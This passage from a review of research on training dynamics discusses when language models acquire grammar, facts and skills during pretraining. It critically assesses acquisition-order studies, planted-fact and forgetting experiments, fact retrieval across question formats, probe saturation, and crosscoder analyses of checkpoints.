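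Every model's predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then counts of two-word sequences, then counts of longer sequences of up to five words. This fits the early stage that Choshen and colleagues saw in their BLiMP scores. Later in training, the larger models' predictions moved further from word frequencies than the smaller models' did.

To compare architectures, Michaelov and colleagues trained six models of each of three types. From step 80 onward, the correlation between any two models' word probabilities was at least 0.93. This is good evidence that architecture makes little difference early on, but the 18 models had at most 169 million parameters and trained on only about 2 billion tokens. The six runs used the same text in the same order for all three architectures, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the text. High correlations are also easier to get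 on word probabilities than on grammar, since every model soon learns which words are common.

Models that learn in the same order can still make different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds. The models' predictions grew more alike between steps 16 and 256, as the models learned word frequencies, and then grew apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did. They found broadly the same pattern in the models' probabilities on BLiMP pairs. This is compatible with Choshen and colleagues' results, because a BLiMP score only records which sentence in a pair a model gives the higher probability, and two models can favor the same sentence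 by very different margins.

### Ninety-one tasks in larger models

The 2026 study by Liu and colleagues extends the question beyond grammar and tests models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 projects. Of its 91 tasks, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple tasks, as in turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers give each model a few worked examples and count its answer as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one.

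With an absolute threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, and the lowest was 0.64. Copying and simple pronoun questions came first, followed by changing letter case, word forms, and then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. Harder tasks and most combinations came last.

Liu and colleagues also predicted that a combined task would not appear before its components, and this held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the combination came before one component, and in three it came before both. If the dates were random and different, the combination would come last a third of the time, so 54 is well above chance. But the order doesn't show that the model builds the combined skill out of the simple ones. A model that gets 90% on one component and 85% on the other, with independent errors, would get about 77% on the combination.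 It would pass the threshold on both components and miss it on the combination, even if it had learned all three at the same time.

The agreement falls sharply under relative thresholds, as the results for 36 pairs of models show:

| Acquisition point | Average correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% correct at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
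| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The size of the drop depended on the models compared. The correlation between two small Pythia models was still 0.87 when the threshold was half of each model's best score. Between the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it fell from 0.72 with a threshold of 50% correct to 0.09 with the relative threshold, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to weak models that meet a relative threshold without being competent. They argue that an absolute threshold marks the point at which a model can actually perform the computation, and that models reach these points in a similar order. Their explanation also fits the good agreement that Evanson and colleagues found with a relative threshold, since those 48 models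 had the same design and training text and probably ended with similar scores.

Some of the agreement between models may also come from failing the same hard tasks, rather than from learning the others in a similar order. Under an absolute threshold, all the tasks that a model never learns tie for last place. If two models failed the same 40 tasks out of 100 and learned the other 60 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.77. Computing the correlation over only the tasks that both models learned would separate the two effects.

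Many of the dates are also imprecise. Some tasks have only 10 or 20 questions, and the checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart. Two tasks learned 15 billion tokens apart can get the same date, and the count of 54 includes such ties as successes. The checkpoint spacing is too coarse for grammar in particular. Oba and Sugawara found that OLMo-2's BLiMP scores levelled off by around 50 billion tokens, so only two or three checkpoints would cover most of the improvement.

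In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". In the Pythia models, which have early checkpoints, probabilities for the correct forms began to rise before 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion, before the first 20-billion-token interval would have ended.

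Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models learn word forms before meanings, but they measured the two in different ways. For meaning, they tracked how similar a word's internal representation was to its representation in the final checkpoint. In Pythia, this similarity levelled off only after 100 billion tokens. A representation can carry a word's meaning long before it stops changing, so the model may have learned the meanings much earlier.

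## Experiments that test what the learning curves measure

A date read from a learning curve is reliable only to the extent that the score reflects what the model has learned. Several experiments test this directly, for example by adding invented facts to the training text and tracking how the model's knowledge of them changes.

### Planted facts

RoBERTa's scores on some fact tests rose slowly throughout training. Models might get better at learning facts as they train, or they might learn a little from each mention of a fact and need many mentions before the right answer becomes their top prediction. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested these explanations by controlling exactly when each fact appeared in a model's training data.

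They resumed training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They kept the original training text but inserted 120 passages, written by GPT-4, about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The models saw 40 of the passages once, 40 ten times word for word, and 40 ten times in different wordings. Repeated showings were 100 training steps apart, or about 420 million tokens.

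Each passage came with 15 test sentences whose last words the model had to predict. Five were copied from the passage, five paraphrased it, and five required the model to combine several of its statements. After every training step, the team recorded ℓ, the log probability of the correct ending, which can rise long before that ending becomes the model's top answer.

The log probability jumped within a few steps of each showing and then fell until the next, but the gains accumulated over repeated showings. The jumps were largest for copied sentences and smallest for sentences that combined statements. They were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion. Models therefore don't get better at taking in facts over this range of training, and the accumulated effect of repeated mentions better explains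 a slowly rising fact score.

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the gain was left *t* steps after the peak that followed the last showing:

R(t) = (ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)) / (ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before))

R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the whole gain is lost. It fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of *t*, so forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. In the larger model at 500 billion tokens, the slope for copied sentences was 0.25 after word-for-word repetition and 0.21 after varied wordings. Exact repetition produced bigger jumps but faster forgetting, and by step 2,000 the two kinds of passage had similar gains.

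The team infers a "learnability threshold" from this. If the gain from one mention disappears before the next, the model never learns the fact, however long it trains. As a simplified example, suppose that each mention adds 0.5 to the log probability of an answer. If the model loses a tenth of its accumulated gain between mentions, the gain builds up toward 5, and the answer becomes about 150 times as probable as at the start. If the model instead loses all of the gain, the answer never becomes more than about 1.65 times as probable.

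The team extrapolated the threshold by extending the fitted lines to zero. The threshold also depends on the training setup. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the estimated threshold was dozens of times shorter. Chang and colleagues measured only probabilities, so we don't know when, or whether, a model would have given a planted fact as its answer. Their earliest checkpoint had already processed more text than RoBERTa did in its whole run, so the experiment doesn't show how models learn facts near the start of training. The smaller model behaved erratically at that checkpoint, which suggests that early learning may be different.

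Still, the results support Chiang and colleagues' suspicion, based on ALBERT's changing answers, that a model loses facts that haven't appeared recently in its training data. When a model keeps partly learning and partly forgetting a fact, a single acquisition date describes the process poorly.

### How often a fact appears

If the effects of repeated mentions add up, models should learn common facts before rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind the RoBERTa study) tracked OLMo-7B's recall of facts in many languages. Accuracy improved over time for most languages and depended mainly on how often a fact appeared in the training text, whatever the language. The model could also recall some rare facts in other languages because it knew them in English. This transfer was limited, happened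 mostly early in pretraining, and typically involved relations between named entities.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, measured how a fact's frequency affects accuracy in eight models with about 170 to 430 million parameters, all trained on Wikipedia. They counted the sentences that mention both entities in a fact, such as a country and its capital. On facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, the models got 79% to 89% right, compared with 26% to 33% on rarer ones. Larger models did better on the rare facts, but size made no consistent difference on the common ones. The counts are rough, since a sentence can mention Germany and Berlin without saying that one is the capital of the other.

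Christoph and colleagues decided against giving each fact a date. A model can guess an answer from related facts, and it can answer correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at a later one. They instead fitted a curve for the chance of a correct answer after *x* mentions:

F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α)

L₀ is the error rate that remains however often a fact is repeated, x₀ sets the starting level, and a higher α means the model gains more from each mention. The fit is loose for common facts. For the larger Llama model, the curve gives 78% accuracy even at 100,000 mentions, while the model got 85% on all facts with 1,024 or more. Averaging over facts avoids choosing an arbitrary date but hides the gains and losses of individual facts.

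In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tracked those gains and losses for real facts. They further trained three finished chat models on 9,171 updated Wikipedia pages related to 100 people and places. After each pass through the pages, they asked the models ten questions about each person or place. They counted a person or place as acquired when the average score reached 60%, retained if the score stayed there or higher, and forgotten if it later fell below 60%.

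The models' predictions of the text improved steadily, but their recall of facts did not. With some training methods, OLMo's average recall peaked at about 49% after two passes and then declined. Models repeatedly learned and forgot facts about well-known people and places, and they hardly learned any about obscure ones. When the team trained the smallest model for 100 passes on only the 100 main pages, recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

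These results are weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining than the results from planted facts. The training updated only a small set of added parameters (LoRA) and repeated a small collection of text many times. With most of the training methods, scores on unrelated multiple-choice questions also fell from the first pass onward, so some of the apparent forgetting may be a loss of skill at answering questions. Some may also be noise, since a drop from 61% to 59% counts as forgetting.

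### One fact in six formats

In RoBERTa's main fact tests, the model had to fill in a blank. A model might answer correctly when asked about a fact in one way but not in another, in which case the measured date of learning would depend partly on the question format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested this on 230 facts, such as capitals, official languages and the instruments musicians play. It used 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, including 100 from the first stage of pretraining and three from the later training that turns it into a chat model.

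They tested every fact in six formats: continuing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right answer, choosing the wrong answer, and judging a statement true or false. Each format had ten wordings. The model counted as retrieving a fact if its average probability for the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, was above 0.6. This means an unadjusted probability above 60% on an open question, 70% on a question with four options, and 80% on a true-or-false question.

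The test rests on a simple prediction. If a model stores each fact in one place that all formats share, it should be able to retrieve the fact in a new format as soon as it can handle that format. For a fact *f* and a format *t*, the rule is

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other formats), E(t))

where E is the first checkpoint at which the model succeeds. E(t) is the first checkpoint at which it retrieves at least a quarter of all the facts in format *t*.

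For example, a model might first complete "The capital city of France is" correctly at step 85,000, and first answer multiple-choice questions correctly for the required quarter of facts at step 99,000. Under the rule, it should choose Paris from four options by step 99,000, the later of the two steps. If it first does so at step 300,000, the case counts against shared storage.

In the smaller model, the rule failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test it. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it failed in 50.3%. These percentages exclude failures where, at the expected step, the model had lost the fact in every other format or had dropped below the required quarter. Including those 175 cases would raise the smaller model's figure to about 55%.

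A high rate of violations could come from a generous definition of readiness, even if the model stores its facts in one place. When a format first counts as ready, the model may still fail on three-quarters of the facts in it, and any of those facts that it already retrieves in another format breaks the rule. The cutoff for a single fact also matters. Raising the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8 hardly changed the smaller model's rate but lowered the larger model's to 33.5%, and it left fewer cases to test.

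When the model could produce an answer itself, the fact appeared on time in another format in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of formats, compared with 3% to 42% when it could only choose an answer. Both ranges exclude true-or-false questions as the second format, because the model learned to handle them so late that most facts were ready by then. We would expect this difference if recognizing an answer takes less knowledge than producing it, even without separate storage.

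Elhelo and colleagues found more direct evidence of separate storage by studying fully trained models. They searched for small sets of components that a model needs for one fact in one format. In tests on official languages with OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set cut accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Because the search was designed to favor components with little effect elsewhere, the results show that some components are specific to a format, but not how much the formats share.

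OLMo-3-7B could fill in blanks by step 70,000, but it didn't reach the required quarter on questions that asked it to choose the wrong answer until step 868,000. It reached that threshold on true-or-false questions only at the end of the long-document stage, when the change of training text may have helped. A study that used only one of these formats could place the same kind of knowledge near the beginning of pretraining or at its end, depending on the format.

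### When a classifier's score goes flat

A different problem with trained-classifier probes is that their accuracy often gets close to its maximum early in training, after which the curve can't show whether the hidden states are still changing. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looks for a measure that keeps changing after accuracy levels off. It uses 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, which cover about 76 billion tokens. A linear classifier had to tell sentences with a morally loaded word from neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Its average accuracy across the model's 16 layers was 94% at step 4,000 and stayed at about 95% from then on.

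The proposed measure is critical noise, the amount of random disturbance that makes the classifier fail. Reblitz-Richardson trained the classifier on normal hidden states *h* and then added random noise ε to each number in the test sentences' hidden states:

σ* = the smallest σ at which accuracy on h + ε falls below 60%, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

The study tried seven values of σ from 0.1 to 100 and averaged σ* over the layers. Mixing up the two kinds of sentence takes more noise when their hidden states are far apart, so critical noise can change while accuracy stays the same.

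At first it seemed to. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, as if the distinction were becoming more fragile. But this noise had a fixed size, and the hidden states did not. Their typical values were about 0.13 in early layers and 1.0 in late ones, so noise of 0.3 swamps an early layer and only mildly disturbs a late one. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the test with each layer's hidden states scaled to the same typical size at every checkpoint:

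| Step | Classifier accuracy | Critical noise, unscaled | Critical noise, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94% | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| 36,000 | 95% | 4.7 | 15.0 |

The decline disappears when the noise is scaled, so the unscaled result is poor evidence that the model kept reorganizing what it had learned about moral words. The paper still recommends unscaled noise for comparing one layer at different checkpoints, on the grounds that the scale within a layer is fixed. But its results suggest that the scale changes during training, since scaling would not have removed the decline if each layer's hidden states had stayed the same size.

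Models' representations can differ even when classifier accuracy does not. In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson trained an early checkpoint further on moral tales, on repeated statements like "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Classifier accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in all three cases, but the repeated statements left the distinction easier to disrupt. This held after scaling, though the scaled difference from the tales was small, with a 95% confidence interval that only just excluded zero. The BERT study's compactness measure, which kept improving after accuracy had levelled off, is better evidence about pretraining itself.

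The noise study also produced an order of learning that looks odd beside the earlier ones. Counting a property as readable at 70% average accuracy, moral words came first and grammar last:

| Property | Step at which it became readable | Accuracy from the words alone |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 1,000 | 86% |
| Positive or negative adjectives | 2,000 | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 5,000 | 63% |
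| Grammatical or scrambled sentences | 6,000 | 59% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees only which words a sentence contains, without a language model. The easier a test is for that classifier, the earlier the property became readable. So the table doesn't show that the model learned morality before grammar. The morality test can be easier because a classifier can use single words such as "betrayed", while the grammar test often depends on word order, as in "She handed finished the report". Word order is also hard to recover here because the study averaged the hidden states of all the words in a sentence before classifying it.

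The contextual test used pairs such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. To check that the classifier wasn't just memorizing such words, Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words. It scored 85% on the finished model, compared with 60% for the classifier that sees only words. In this version, accuracy passed 70% at step 3,000 instead of 5,000, so even careful probing can place the same property at different steps in training.

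### Readable information and used information

A classifier can find information in the hidden states that the model never uses to predict words. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether its answers change. Doing this across checkpoints is difficult because each checkpoint arranges its hidden states differently, so analyses of different checkpoints can't be directly compared.

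Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, got around this with a crosscoder, a small network that analyzes several checkpoints together. They ran the same text through two or three checkpoints of a model and collected the hidden states *x* from the middle layer of each. The crosscoder combines these into a single list *f* of 16,384 features and then uses that list to reconstruct the hidden state of every checkpoint *c*:

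f = ReLU(Σ W_enc,c · x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec,c · f + b_dec,c

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes active features, so only a few features respond to any given word. Each checkpoint has its own weights, W, but all checkpoints share the same list of features. Feature 7489, for example, responds to the singular noun "woman" and is the same feature at every checkpoint, even if the checkpoints represent it differently.

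The team then estimated how much each feature helps the model choose the right verb form. They used a measure, *m*, equal to the log probability of the wrong form minus that of the right one. For example, if a model gives "annoy" a probability of 8% and "annoys" 2% after "The cats", *m* is −1.39. If switching off a feature changes these probabilities to 5% and 4%, *m* rises to −0.22, so the feature's effect is about 1.2. A feature that the model doesn't use for this choice has an effect near zero, even if a classifier can easily read it.

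To compare checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues divided the size of a feature's effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, they compared checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The "woman" feature had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34, so its effect was largest at the first checkpoint. A feature for nouns made from verbs, such as "performance", had shares of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82, so it had no measurable effect at the first checkpoint and its largest effect at the last.

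Features for particular words and word pieces generally became less important during training, while features for broader grammatical classes became more important. This continued after accuracy on subject-verb agreement had levelled off above 90% at around 4 billion tokens. Some of the most important features at 286 billion tokens had little effect at 4 billion. A behavioural probe would show a flat line over that period, although the model was changing how it reached the same answers.

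The multilingual model BLOOM-1B changed in a similar way. Early in training, it had separate features for some grammatical roles in different languages, and later it relied more on shared ones. Its agreement scores were similar at 55 and 341 billion tokens, but the languages shared more of their most important features at the later checkpoint. The overlap was greatest among languages written in the Latin alphabet and smaller for Hindi and Arabic.

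The method is better at showing that a feature's role changed than at dating the change. There are only three checkpoints, so a feature that becomes important between 4 and 286 billion tokens could have done so at almost any point in the second phase. The shares also don't show the size or direction of an effect, so a feature that hurts the model's answers at one checkpoint and helps at another can appear to have the same role at both. The team also estimated the effects from gradients instead of switching off each feature. Earlier work found that such estimates usually agree well with direct interventions, but the estimates don't strictly prove that a feature caused an answer.
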